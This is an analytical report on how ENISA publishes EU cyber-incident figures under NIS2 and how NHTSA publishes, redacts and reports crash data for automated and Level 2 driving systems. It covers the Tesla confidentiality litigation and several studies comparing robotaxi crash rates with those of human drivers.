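NIS2 replaced all three systems with one. Article 23 defines a significant incident as one that has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss for the company, or considerable damage to others. An incident can therefore count even if it did no harm. The article sets no minimum number of users affected or hours of disruption. The Commission had to set more detailed criteria for cloud providers, search engines and several other digital services, and can choose to do so for telecom operators.

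Every three months, each country's single point of contact must send ENISA a summary with "anonymised and aggregated data on significant incidents, incidents, cyber threats and near misses". A near miss is an event that could have compromised a system but was stopped or came to nothing. Companies do not have to report near misses, but Article 30 lets anyone report them voluntarily without taking on extra obligations. The number of near misses in the summary therefore depends heavily on companies' willingness to report them, and a country with a high count may have careful companies rather than weak defences.

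If national authorities follow NIS2's wording strictly, they remove names and combine the data before ENISA receives them. This protects companies better than the telecom system, in which ENISA held a coded record of each incident, but it makes errors harder to catch. From the telecom records for 2021, ENISA could see that three countries had reported the same failure of a messaging service, which three national totals would not have shown. Under NIS2, ENISA also receives separate details of significant incidents that concern two or more countries, which partly addresses the problem.

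ENISA must report its findings every six months, but only to the Cooperation Group and the network of national computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs). Article 23 does not require anyone to publish these findings or the quarterly summaries, so ENISA could reduce or stop its public charts in CIRAS without breaching that article. After consulting the company, an authority may, but need not, inform the public about a single incident or make the company do so, if this would help to prevent or handle an incident or is otherwise in the public interest. Companies must, where appropriate, warn the customers whom an incident is likely to affect.

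The Directive does require ENISA to present a broader report on the state of cybersecurity in the EU to the European Parliament every two years. Under Article 18, reproduced in *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, the report must summarise the findings of ENISA's technical situation reports on incidents and threats, but it need not give the number of filings. *European cyber security watchdog* (Kitson, 2026) describes what seems to be the latest edition, in which ENISA rated the threat level for 2025 and 2026 as "substantial". Readers can't infer the filings from this rating because it is a judgement based on many kinds of evidence.

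### The break in October 2024

On 18 October 2024, NIS2 repealed the first NIS Directive and deleted Article 19 of the eIDAS Regulation and Article 40 of the telecoms code. ENISA's summaries for 2024 therefore cover about nine and a half months under the old rules and two and a half under the new ones.

The legal change did not take effect everywhere at once, because Article 40 was part of a directive, which works through national laws that generally stay in force until each parliament changes them. Article 19 was part of a regulation, which applies directly, so it ceased to apply in every country on the same date, a few months before the summaries for 2024 were due. This may be why six member states were missing from the trust-services edition while participation in the telecom edition held steady, although Naydenov and colleagues give no reason for the gap.

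NIS2 also depends on national laws, and many governments missed the October 2024 deadline for adopting them. ENISA was still helping countries finish this work during 2025, according to its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026). Austria expected its law to take effect only later in 2026. For at least two years, any European total therefore combines countries that have switched to the new rules with countries that have not.

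The telecoms count could rise sharply, because the quarterly summaries are supposed to cover the incidents that companies have notified, without the old EU-wide threshold. If Romania alone passed on 861 incidents, the number it recorded in 2024, the European figure would be several times that year's 188, even if networks were as reliable as before. There is a similar break in the count for trust services, where the last edition had only 44 incidents, so a few new near misses would look like a trend.

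ENISA could preserve both series by continuing to publish telecom and trust-service incidents separately and marking those that would have met the old criteria. To do this, it would need individual records, or at least more detailed totals than Article 23 requires. The Directive allows ENISA to issue technical guidance on what the summaries should contain, and ENISA could use that guidance to ask for this data.

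### The first figures for 2025

ENISA's public charts included 2025 data by February 2026, when Otmar Lendl of CERT.at, Austria's national incident response team, harshly criticized them in *Incident Reporting* (2026). Lendl describes a timeline on which most bars cover a year but the last four cover a quarter each. The first eight years contain only incidents in the sector "other", which he takes to be telecom reports, and the NIS sectors appear from 2020. A reader who did not know this could mistake the arrival of new reporters for a rise in incidents.

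The most striking change is that malicious actions overtook system failures as a cause of incidents in 2025, after years in which system failures had far outnumbered them. The shift may be real, since attacks on European organisations may well have increased. But Lendl found no explanation in the charts or in ENISA's presentation of them, and points out that Austria's voluntary reports under the first NIS Directive contained a much higher share of malicious activity than its compulsory ones.

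A shift towards voluntary reporting could produce the whole change. Suppose authorities receive 100 compulsory reports a year, 20 of them about attacks. In the first year they also receive 20 voluntary reports, 16 of them about attacks, so attacks make up 36 of 120 reports, or 30%. The next year companies send 100 voluntary reports, with the same 80% share of attacks. Attacks now make up 100 of 200 reports, or 50%, although the compulsory reports have not changed. Lendl asks for separate figures for compulsory and voluntary reports, which would show whether something like this happened in 2025.

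Lendl also heard that one medium-sized member state receives fewer reports than Austria, and worries that a small country with very low thresholds could outweigh larger ones in the totals. According to ENISA's *Incident reporting*, the agency runs a tool that gathers national reporting thresholds by sector, but outsiders can do little with thresholds to correct a total that does not show how much each country contributed.

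Some of the remedies would not identify anyone. ENISA could show how reports per inhabitant are distributed across the 27 member states without naming them. It could also line up each country's figures by the number of months since its NIS2 law took effect, so that a jump caused by the law would appear at the same point for every country. CERT.at does not consider the current charts "fit for decision making". Its criticism carries some weight because it belongs to the CSIRTs network and receives ENISA's findings.

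### Why the Threat Landscape is a different count

ENISA's best-known incident figures come from another publication, the yearly Threat Landscape. The 2025 edition analysed nearly 4,900 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025, but most of its evidence came from sources other than the confidential filings. SecurityWeek's *Many Attacks Aimed at EU Targeted OT, Says Cybersecurity Agency* lists the sources as publicly reported incidents and attacks reported by EU countries and by members of an ENISA information-sharing programme.

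The Threat Landscape covers attacks, while the filings mostly describe failures with no malicious cause. ENISA's telecom and trust-service editions for 2024 together contain 232 incidents, of which only about 21 were malicious, and some of those were arson or cable theft. A failed software update that cuts off a million telephone customers would appear in the filings but not in the Threat Landscape.

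More than half of the incidents in ENISA's Threat Landscape would probably never lead to a compulsory filing, which a company generally has to make only when an incident has, or could have, a serious effect. According to CADE's *ENISA report warns of rising cyber threats across europe*, 77% of the incidents in the 2025 edition were distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website with traffic, and most had little impact. For the next edition, ENISA (2026) puts the DDoS share at 51.3% and attributes 57.3% of all incidents to ideological motives. Hinton (2026), in *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026 Separates Volume From Impact*, reports that ENISA found the ideological attacks caused no large-scale or significant impact.

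Public sources are biased toward attacks that the attackers publicize. Political hackers announce their attacks to get attention, and ransomware gangs post victims' names on leak sites to press them to pay. A company that pays quietly may never appear in these sources. Filings are limited instead to what victims notice and are willing to report.

Readers also cannot safely compare one Threat Landscape with the next. The 2026 edition covers calendar year 2025, so it shares six months with its predecessor, and Hinton gives its total as 8,257 incidents. Based on the published shares, incidents other than DDoS attacks rose from about 1,100 in the earlier edition to about 4,000. Even if all of the earlier 1,100 had happened in the six shared months, the second half of 2025 would have had about 2,900, far more than the whole previous period. A change in what ENISA collected or how it classified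 incidents seems more likely than such a sudden surge.

Adding the Threat Landscape to the filings would count some incidents twice, because national authorities contribute to both, and outsiders cannot remove the duplicates without names. Even two counts based on attacks can differ widely. EuRepoC (2026), a research project that tracks cyber operations, recorded 179 operations against EU targets in 2025, while ENISA counted 8,257 incidents for the same year. EuRepoC's count of operations fell from 211 in 2024, but the number of EU targets affected rose from 357 to 388.

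## What NHTSA publishes about automated-driving crashes and what it withholds

NHTSA collects its crash reports under a Standing General Order, first issued in June 2021 and amended three times since. *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) relies on a section of federal vehicle-safety law that lets NHTSA require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". Using this power let NHTSA avoid writing a regulation, which would normally have required public consultation first. The order binds only companies that NHTSA names in it and formally notifies.

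NHTSA's reporting requirement covered 106 companies in May 2026, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the data collection. They include carmakers such as Ford and Ferrari, developers of self-driving shuttles and trucks, parts suppliers such as Bosch, and the chip designer Nvidia. Car owners and independent dealers do not have to report.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving under at least some conditions. A Level 2 advanced driver assistance system (Level 2 ADAS), such as Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed, but a human driver must watch the road throughout.

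### Which crashes companies must report

A crash is reportable only if it happened on a public road in the US and the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. An attempt to switch the system on counts as engagement, even if the car rejected it. The reporting deadline depends on the harm and the kind of system.

| Result of the crash | ADS | Level 2 ADAS |
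|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital for treatment | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| An airbag deployed | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needed towing | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage only, probably over $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Property damage only, probably $1,000 or less, and the ADS vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

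A robotaxi operator must file a report if its vehicle scrapes a parked car, even if nobody is hurt, but a Level 2 car that does the same damage never enters the data. The data also exclude a crash in which another driver taps the bumper of a robotaxi waiting at a red light and causes $600 of damage. NHTSA designed its reporting criteria to filter out such cases because it found that minor collisions rarely gave it anything to investigate.

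The reporting deadline runs from the day the company has "notice" of the crash. Notice can come from the vehicle's own data, a customer, a lawsuit or a newspaper, and the company must report even if it has not verified the allegation. If it receives important new information about certain fields, such as injury severity or whether the system was engaged, it must send an update the following month. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

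Earlier versions of the order required companies to report the most serious crashes within one day. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) explains that companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet this deadline, while NHTSA often did not begin its own follow-up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly notable crash.

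### The first release and the monthly files

NHTSA first published the data in June 2022, as one summary report on ADS crashes and another on Level 2 crashes, together with the underlying data files. It now updates the files every month. There is one file for each kind of system and a third for crashes where the company did not report which kind was engaged. Reports filed before 16 June 2025 are in a separate archive because the form changed on that date.

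NHTSA reproduces what the companies submitted, including their mistakes, apart from the redactions and five fields it adds, such as a report number and the submission date. For example, companies sometimes recorded a Level 2 system as an ADS, or the reverse, and NHTSA was still working with them in 2025 to correct this.

NHTSA keeps the complete dataset separate from the public one. The National Archives' *Request for Disposition Authority* (2024) lists both the original and a "Public Use Copy" and classes both as temporary, so the agency may eventually destroy them.

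### One crash in the file

Just after 3 a.m. on 31 October 2025, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 was stopped in a lane of the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona. A Ford pickup hit it from behind, and the Tesla's driver died. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes this crash and a similar one in Florida. The news site Electrek matched both crashes to rows in NHTSA's Level 2 file.

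A row in that file contains the following kinds of information.

| Subject | What the public can see | What NHTSA removes or may remove |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Name of the reporting company | – |
| Vehicle | Make, model and model year | Last six digits of the vehicle identification number |
| Date and time | Month, year and time of day | Day of the month |
| Place | City, state and type of road | Address, postcode and coordinates |
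| Crash | Speed beforehand, road surface, what the vehicle collided with | – |
| Harm | Most severe injury alleged, airbag deployment, damaged areas of the vehicle | – |
| System | ADS or Level 2, and whether it was engaged | Feature version, if the company claims it |
| Operating conditions | – | Whether the vehicle was inside them, if the company claims it |
| Narrative | Any part that the company has not claimed | The claimed part, often all of it |

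The row for the Mesa crash therefore shows that Tesla had verified that a driver-assistance system was engaged and that the car was travelling at 0 mph. Tesla claimed all three of the fields that companies may claim as confidential. Readers cannot tell from the row whether the driver was using Autopilot or the more advanced Full Self-Driving, which software release was running, or whether Tesla had designed the system for that road. (The conditions a system is designed for, which can include road types, speeds and weather, are called its "operational design domain".) Most importantly, they cannot tell why the car had stopped.

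*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) explains how Electrek matches a row in NHTSA's crash data to a specific crash. The data gives times in UTC, seven hours ahead of Arizona, so a time shortly after 10:00 fits a local crash shortly after 3 a.m. The reporters then compare the city, vehicle and outcome with police and press accounts. Fatal crashes are rare enough in any one city that often only one fits.

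This is a form of re-identification, and it shows that removing the day and the street gives little protection when the local news has covered the crash. Most minor crashes never make the news, so their rows are much harder to match. Even a successful match does not recover the fields that the company has claimed as confidential, so Electrek could establish which crash a row described but not what the software did.

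### How a company claims confidentiality

NHTSA decided in advance that only three fields could contain confidential business information: the feature version, the operating conditions and the narrative. It reasoned that the other fields cover the kind of facts already found in police reports and public crash databases. In the order, NHTSA warns companies that it intends to publish those other fields and gives "no assurance" that it will withhold them.

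That wording has a legal purpose. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which the order cites, the US Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. NHTSA refused that assurance for most of the form, which made it harder for a company to claim later that those fields are confidential.

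To claim that one of the three fields is confidential, the company ticks a box next to it on the online form. If the field is the version or the operating conditions, the software then hides the whole answer. In the narrative, the company must put brackets around the words it wants to hide. Without brackets, the claim is invalid and NHTSA may publish the text. The company must also email NHTSA's Chief Counsel a request with supporting arguments, a signed certificate, and both a complete and a redacted copy of the report. One request can cover every report the company submits at the same time.

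When a company properly claims that information is confidential, NHTSA withholds it until the Chief Counsel rules on the claim, and the order sets no deadline for that ruling. A reader who sees a redacted field therefore cannot tell whether NHTSA has accepted the claim or has not yet considered it.

NHTSA tells companies to claim confidentiality only for the specific information that the law protects. Bracketing a sentence about how a sensor works would fit that instruction, but claiming an entire narrative, including the weather and the direction of travel, seems hard to reconcile with it.

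The monthly files also leave out most of what NHTSA learns when it follows up on a report. For example, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers data NHTSA requested about 22 crashes that Tesla had reported under the order, and Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers data about another eight. The letters are public, but Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold all the marked information in the attachments.

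### Which companies hide their narratives

Lambert found that Tesla had submitted roughly 85% of all Level 2 reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, and had redacted the narrative in 99.9% of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted essentially none. If these figures are right, only about four of Tesla's narratives are public, and around 85% of the narratives in the Level 2 data are hidden because of one company's policy. (Tesla's drivers probably use these systems for more miles than anyone else's, which may explain its large share.)

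Ford and GM sell driver-assistance systems in the same market as Tesla and publish their accounts of crashes, which weakens the argument that crash narratives are inherently commercially sensitive. Tesla could argue that its narratives contain more technical detail because its cars send back more data, but that would justify withholding only those details, and Tesla withholds almost every narrative.

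A missing narrative can also make other fields less useful. The form lets companies answer some questions with "Unknown, see Narrative", and readers learn nothing from that answer if the company has hidden the narrative.

### The lawsuits over Tesla's data

The *Washington Post* sued NHTSA under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records unless an exemption applies. The newspaper wanted the hidden fields and the exact crash locations. According to The Drive, Tesla opposed disclosure, arguing that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software.

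On 25 March 2026, a federal judge in Washington, D.C. ruled mostly in Tesla's favour (FOIA Advisor, *Court opinions*, 2026). NHTSA may withhold Tesla's version information and narratives under FOIA Exemption 4, which protects confidential commercial information. The judge found that publishing them would cause competitive harm, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

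The *Post* did better on the other points. The judge found that NHTSA had not justified its redactions of other manufacturers' information, because it had relied mainly on the companies' requests and its own past decisions to grant them. NHTSA had also not proved that disclosing whether Tesla's cars were inside their permitted operating conditions would cause foreseeable harm, so the withholding of that information remained in dispute. The judge thought the privacy interest in crash locations was "barely greater than de minimis", or almost negligible, but wanted more information before weighing it against the public interest.

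Two parts of the judge's reasoning matter for future disclosure. First, the judge asked how Tesla itself treats the information and gave no weight to what the rest of the industry does, so Ford's openness did not help the *Post*. Tesla's case was helped by its consistency in keeping such information confidential. It has also sought confidentiality outside the US. Popa reports that the Dutch regulator that approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026 sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. Second, the *Post* had pointed out that Tesla owners can see some of their own data on a phone or the car's screen, but the judge did not think this made the combined data public.

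Second, NHTSA had "routinely" granted Tesla's requests, with few exceptions, and the judge found that Tesla had reasonably come to rely on this. The argument is somewhat circular, since NHTSA withholds the narratives because they are confidential, and they are confidential partly because NHTSA has withheld them in the past. The argument also gives other companies a reason to claim confidentiality for every narrative from the start, because a company that has published its narratives for years would find it harder to show that it normally keeps them private.

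In September 2025 a different judge in the same court had already upheld NHTSA's decision to withhold Tesla data from a requester named Greenspan, who argued that similar information had appeared in news stories and leaks. According to the Department of Justice's summary, *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025), a requester must point to specific public information that duplicates what the agency is withholding. Electrek's matches would probably fail this test, because a news report about the Mesa crash describes the same event as Tesla's narrative but does not reproduce what Tesla told NHTSA about the software.

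### The 2026 renewal

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect this kind of information. In March 2023, OMB approved the crash reports for three years. NHTSA invited comments on a renewal in March 2026 and sent the request to OMB in May. NHTSA called the request an "extension" in March and a "reinstatement" in May, which suggests that the old approval expired in between. No one is legally required to answer a federal information request that lacks a valid approval number, so any gap might have given a company some defence for not filing a report.

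NHTSA received 14 comments, four of them from one person, and most supported the renewal. Consumer Reports (2026) supported it but objected to the redactions. It accepted that some technical specifications deserve protection, but argued that companies should almost never be able to keep secret what happened in a crash on a public road. It also cited a survey in which 89% of Americans said that self-driving companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators. That result supports compulsory reporting, but the question did not cover whether regulators should publish the reports.

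Consumer Reports also proposed changing what counts as notice, so that a company with the technical ability to detect crashes would have a duty to find and report them. Ford had learned of two fatal BlueCruise crashes only from outsiders, although it was already collecting data from its vehicles for other purposes.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most large carmakers, objected to continuing the order in its current form. Its comment focused on burden and data quality and did not ask for more confidentiality, so the trade-secret argument comes mainly from Tesla's position in court. The Alliance asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 reports, arguing that the driver remains responsible and that the agency has other sources of safety data. It also asked for a shorter engagement window of five seconds, as in a United Nations rule on driver assistance, and for deadlines in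 business days. It argued that the reporting obligation should go through formal rulemaking because it will soon cover most new cars.

NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours and that the whole industry spends 19,208 hours a year on them, down from 31,319 in the previous estimate, at a cost of about $2.4 million. The Alliance objects that this leaves out the time companies spend examining every crash they hear about to decide whether they must report it. It cites an average of about 18,000 injury, death and damage claims and notices a year from 2018 to 2022. The criticism is fair but may not change the total much. If screening each one took 15 minutes, the work would add 4,500 hours, less than a quarter of NHTSA's estimate, and bring the cost to about $3 million, spread over more than 100 companies.

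NHTSA kept the order as it was. It said that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations, and that a 30-second window captures crashes while control is passing between the car and the driver. It also declined to require mileage figures because it regards the order as an early-warning system, not a way to compare companies. It thought several other proposals, such as reporting near misses and independently verifying reports, would add too much work or delay.

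On publication, NHTSA replied that federal law forbids it to release confidential business information or personal information, even to state governments. It promised to keep reviewing whether it can release more and to consider presenting the data more usefully. NHTSA is right about the law but leaves out that it makes the initial decision on whether a company's information qualifies as confidential, and it has chosen to grant nearly all of Tesla's claims.

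NHTSA also rejected requests for more detailed fields, such as traffic congestion and signal timing, partly because companies can put relevant details in the narrative. That may be adequate for NHTSA's investigators, who can read the whole report, but it helps the public little because most Level 2 narratives are withheld.

The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and could change this when it does. It could split the narrative into a plain description of the crash and a technical section, and let companies claim confidentiality only for the technical section. If it announced beforehand that it would publish the description, companies would have no assurance of privacy for that part, just as they have none now for the city or the vehicle's speed. Tesla might well challenge such a rule in court, and the rule would probably not make public the thousands of narratives the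 company has already filed.

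## What readers have learned from the NHTSA crash data

NHTSA publishes its crash files with warnings about the missing mileage, the duplicate rows and first reports that may be incomplete. A company filing a first report may know, for example, that an airbag deployed but not whether anyone was hurt. Companies also differ widely in how much they learn about crashes involving their vehicles, so NHTSA tells readers not to assume that the reports are statistically representative of all crashes.

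*A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) points out that readers can't calculate crash rates from the data because it doesn't include mileage. Even with mileage, differences in how crashes are detected can mislead readers.

### Two carmakers with the same crashes

In a hypothetical example, two carmakers sell cars with Level 2 systems. Each maker's customers drive 200 million miles a year with the system on and have 500 crashes serious enough to report, ten of them fatal. Maker A's cars transmit crash data automatically, so Maker A learns of 90% of its crashes. Maker B relies on complaints, lawsuits and news stories, and learns of only 20%. Fatal crashes attract more attention, so B still learns of eight of its ten.

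| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual crashes | 500 | 500 |
| Reported crashes | 450 | 100 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 2.25 | 0.5 |
| Reported fatal crashes | 10 | 8 |
| Fatal share of reported crashes | 2.2% | 8% |

Maker A appears to have 4.5 times as many crashes as B, and dividing by mileage doesn't correct this. A reader who compares severity instead will think B's crashes are nearly four times as likely to kill someone. If B installs better telemetry and detects 60% of its crashes the following year, its reports will triple even though its cars are no more dangerous.

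Anyone who knew the detection rates could divide 450 by 0.9 and 100 by 0.2 and get 500 both times. Outsiders don't know these rates, and B may not know its own. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) describes a field in the files for how the company first learned of the crash, such as from vehicle telemetry, a complaint or the police. If nearly all of a carmaker's reports come from complaints, the company is probably missing many crashes.

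Underreporting is a smaller problem for robotaxis, because their operators monitor them closely and the vehicles record a lot of data. It may be serious for Level 2 cars. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) accuses many companies of having "drastically underreported" crashes, but does not estimate how many are missing.

### How the amendments broke the series

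The original June 2021 order went to 108 companies, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. That number changed as NHTSA amended the order.

| Version | Date | Companies named | Likely effect on the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | June 2021 | 108 | Start of the series |
| First amendment | August 2021 | – | Probably small |
| Second amendment | April 2023 | 114 | Probably small |
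| Third amendment | In force from June 2025 | 106 | Large, and different for ADS and Level 2 |

The 2021 and 2023 amendments probably had only a small effect because, according to NHTSA, the definition of a crash has stayed consistent since 2021 and the definition of "notice" has changed little.

Among other changes, the third amendment ended the rule that a Level 2 crash was reportable whenever a vehicle needed towing. Since June 2025, a Level 2 car can be wrecked without appearing in the files if the crash meets none of NHTSA's other criteria.

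The wording for pedestrians and cyclists also became narrower. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Sidley, shows that the old order covered crashes "involving" a vulnerable road user, while the new one covers only a "strike". If a Level 2 car brakes for a pedestrian and another car hits it from behind, the old wording arguably required a report, but the new wording requires one only if the crash meets another reporting criterion.

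The old order covered every crash involving an ADS vehicle, however slight. The new one leaves out most minor bumps by other vehicles, which makes ADS vehicles look safer in the data even if nothing has changed on the road.

Ending most duplicate reports reduces the number of rows in the data without changing the number of crashes. General Motors used to file a second report for each crash of its robotaxi subsidiary Cruise. The contractor Transdev did the same for crashes of Waymo vehicles that its test drivers were supervising. NHTSA found that these duplicates had little value for investigations and sometimes caused confusion.

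Companies also no longer have to file a monthly report when they have no crashes. This saves work, but a missing report can now mean either that a company had no crashes or that it failed to report one. NHTSA checks police reports, press coverage and consumer complaints for crashes that companies should have reported.

Even NHTSA has changed what it counts in its own charts. For the ADS chart, it used to count vehicles equipped with an ADS. It now counts crashes in which the company reported that an ADS was engaged, and omits those where the company did not specify the system. NHTSA recognizes that such changes make reports harder to compare. In 2026 it gave comparability with earlier reports as one reason to keep the 30-second engagement window.

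### Counts before and after June 2025

NHTSA analysts counted the distinct ADS crashes up to the third amendment. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) gives figures for light vehicles. A safety driver is a person in the car who can take over during testing.

| Period | Crashes | Share with no safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2021 | 65 | 5% |
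| 2022 | 148 | 14% |
| 2023 | 295 | 70% |
| 2024 | 495 | 84% |
| January–June 2025 | 434 | 89% |

The early figures mostly describe supervised tests and the later ones mostly describe driverless cars, so the series would be hard to interpret even if the rules had stayed the same.

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) joined the old and new files and found 1,622 crashes from January 2025 to August 2026. If these include all 434 crashes from the first half of 2025, about 1,190 remain for the next 14 months, or 85 a month, up from 72 before the amendment. Jang also excluded some kinds of incident that Espeland counted, so the increase was probably larger. Growth in the robotaxi fleets evidently added more crashes to the data than the narrower rules removed.

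Readers can work around the break by counting only crashes that both versions cover almost completely, such as those with an airbag deployment or a visible injury. Jang's totals imply 103 of these in 2021–2024 and 216 in the following 20 months. Their share of all crashes barely changed, from 12% to 13%, although removing minor crashes should have raised it. This is possibly because robotaxis carry expensive sensors on the outside, so even a light scrape can cost more than the new $1,000 threshold.

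NHTSA's forecasts are of little help because they are much higher than past reports suggest. The agency expects about 5,425 ADS crash reports a year, but Jang found only 3,336 distinct ADS reports in five years of files. It also expects 3,704 Level 2 reports a year, but Lambert's figures for Tesla imply only about 4,700 in total since the order began.

### How 1,692 rows became a crash rate

The most useful independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. The researchers, who work for the IIHS, began with the ADS files for July 2021 to December 2024 and discarded most of the rows.

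| Step | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Rows in the files | 1,692 |
| Distinct incidents | 977 |
| Real crashes on public roads with the ADS driving | 736 |
| Crashes that a person might have reported to police | 159 |
| Waymo cars with no human driver | 64 |

The severity step matters most because human crash figures come from police reports, which leave out the roughly half of all crashes that people never report, while robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact. To make the figures comparable, Teoh and colleagues read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. At least two of the three authors had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

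To check these judgements, they searched NHTSA's other fields for signs of police involvement. They found them in 16% of the crashes they had judged not reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the reportable ones. The judgements therefore seem reasonable on average, though individual ones could easily be wrong.

Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, about 50 million miles in the period. Its crash rate over those miles was 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, with freeways excluded. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher than the human rate, based on two Waymo crashes.

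The result depends heavily on the severity judgement. Without it, the count for Waymo's driverless cars is 372 crashes, or about 7.4 per million miles, which is well above the human rate. For Waymo to match the human rate, about 139 of the 308 excluded crashes (45%) would have to have been reportable, which seems unlikely given how rarely the police were involved.

Differences in where the cars drove are a more serious concern. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues could not adjust for this because they lacked mileage by speed limit. Their finding of 81% fewer injury crashes should also be read with caution, because about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had no occupants who could be injured.

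Waymo's own researchers, led by Kusano, reached similar conclusions. As Jang summarises, their study of 7.1 million miles found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury. A later study covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The researchers dealt with under-reporting by adding an estimate of the crashes that people do not report, or by comparing only serious crashes, such as those with airbag deployments. The first method assumes that unreported crashes resemble the minor ones in Waymo's reports.

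Waymo's and IIHS's findings agree, which is reassuring, but both rely on Waymo's mileage figures and its descriptions of its crashes. IIHS did select and judge the reports independently.

### Comparing crash types without mileage

Most robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage data, so Jang studied what kinds of crashes occur. This approach can cover every company, but it cannot show how often a company's vehicles crash.

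Jang reduced 3,773 filings to 2,450 crashes and compared the 828 from 2021–2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort the narratives into standard crash types. The main comparisons were limited to driverless operation and used several definitions of a serious crash, to see which differences remained.

Two differences between driverless and human crashes held under every definition. Driverless crashes were 19% to 56% as likely as human ones to involve only one vehicle, and 23% to 46% as likely to involve a vehicle turning across another's path. The single-vehicle finding is firmer, because Teoh and colleagues also found 85% fewer of these crashes per mile. For the turning crashes, Jang could not directly measure how often the model assigned the wrong type.

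Jang also found that in serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit. For human drivers the ratio is one to one, because an ordinary rear-end crash has one driver who hits and one who is hit. This suggests that driverless cars rarely run into the vehicle ahead, but it does not rule out that their abrupt braking causes others to run into them.

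The study also exposed some traps in the files:

- Waymo enters "None" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects only "None" for 2021–2024 gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.
- In 791 crashes only the ADS vehicle was towed, and in 159 the other vehicle was. Operators often tow a robotaxi that cannot continue by itself, even if the damage is slight. If any tow counts as a sign of a serious crash, backing crashes look ten times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers. If only tows of the other vehicle count, no backing crashes qualify.
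- Serious driverless crashes caused an injury 28% of the time, compared with 66% for human crashes. Among occupied driverless cars the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about two-fifths of the gap.

The narratives are a weaker source than they look because the companies write them. In 26 crashes, the location of the damage indicated that the ADS vehicle had hit the other one. The language model, using only the company's account, classified seven of them that way. Narratives also omit facts that the company entered elsewhere on the form. The model classified almost half of the crashes with a named police agency as unreportable because the narrative didn't mention the police.

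Researchers still disagree about how to count crashes. Teoh and colleagues complained that NHTSA assigns incident identifiers by company instead of by crash. Jang found that the identifiers already linked 149 groups of reports from Cruise and GM and 139 from Waymo and Transdev, and missed only five pairs. NHTSA may have improved the identifiers in the meantime. In its April 2026 letter, the IIHS asked for one record per crash, so that a researcher could download the file, run a program and get usable results.

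### Patterns and defect investigations

NHTSA's own analysts used individual reports to look for hazards that a count would not reveal. Espeland describes 303 crashes in which two vehicles going the same way sideswiped each other or collided at an angle. In 94% of them, the other vehicle hit the ADS vehicle. About a quarter of the struck driverless cars were picking up a passenger, but none of the struck cars with a safety driver were. In two of the narratives, a passenger opened a rear door into the path of a passing car. A company could respond by choosing safer stopping places or warning passengers before they open the door.

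The order's main purpose is to find defects. Before 2021, carmakers sent NHTSA quarterly reports on some deaths and injuries. They had to report a death only if someone had made a claim or alleged a defect, and the reports did not identify vehicles with driving automation. The order gave NHTSA earlier and more specific leads.

In its 2026 notice, NHTSA credits investigations to the Level 2 reports but doesn't name those investigations, and it links no recall to a particular filing. The evidence that it follows up on reports is clearer. For example, it asked Tesla for more data on 30 crashes. NHTSA also says that it chose which reports to keep in 2025 based on which kinds had most informed its investigations.

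### How readers misuse the counts

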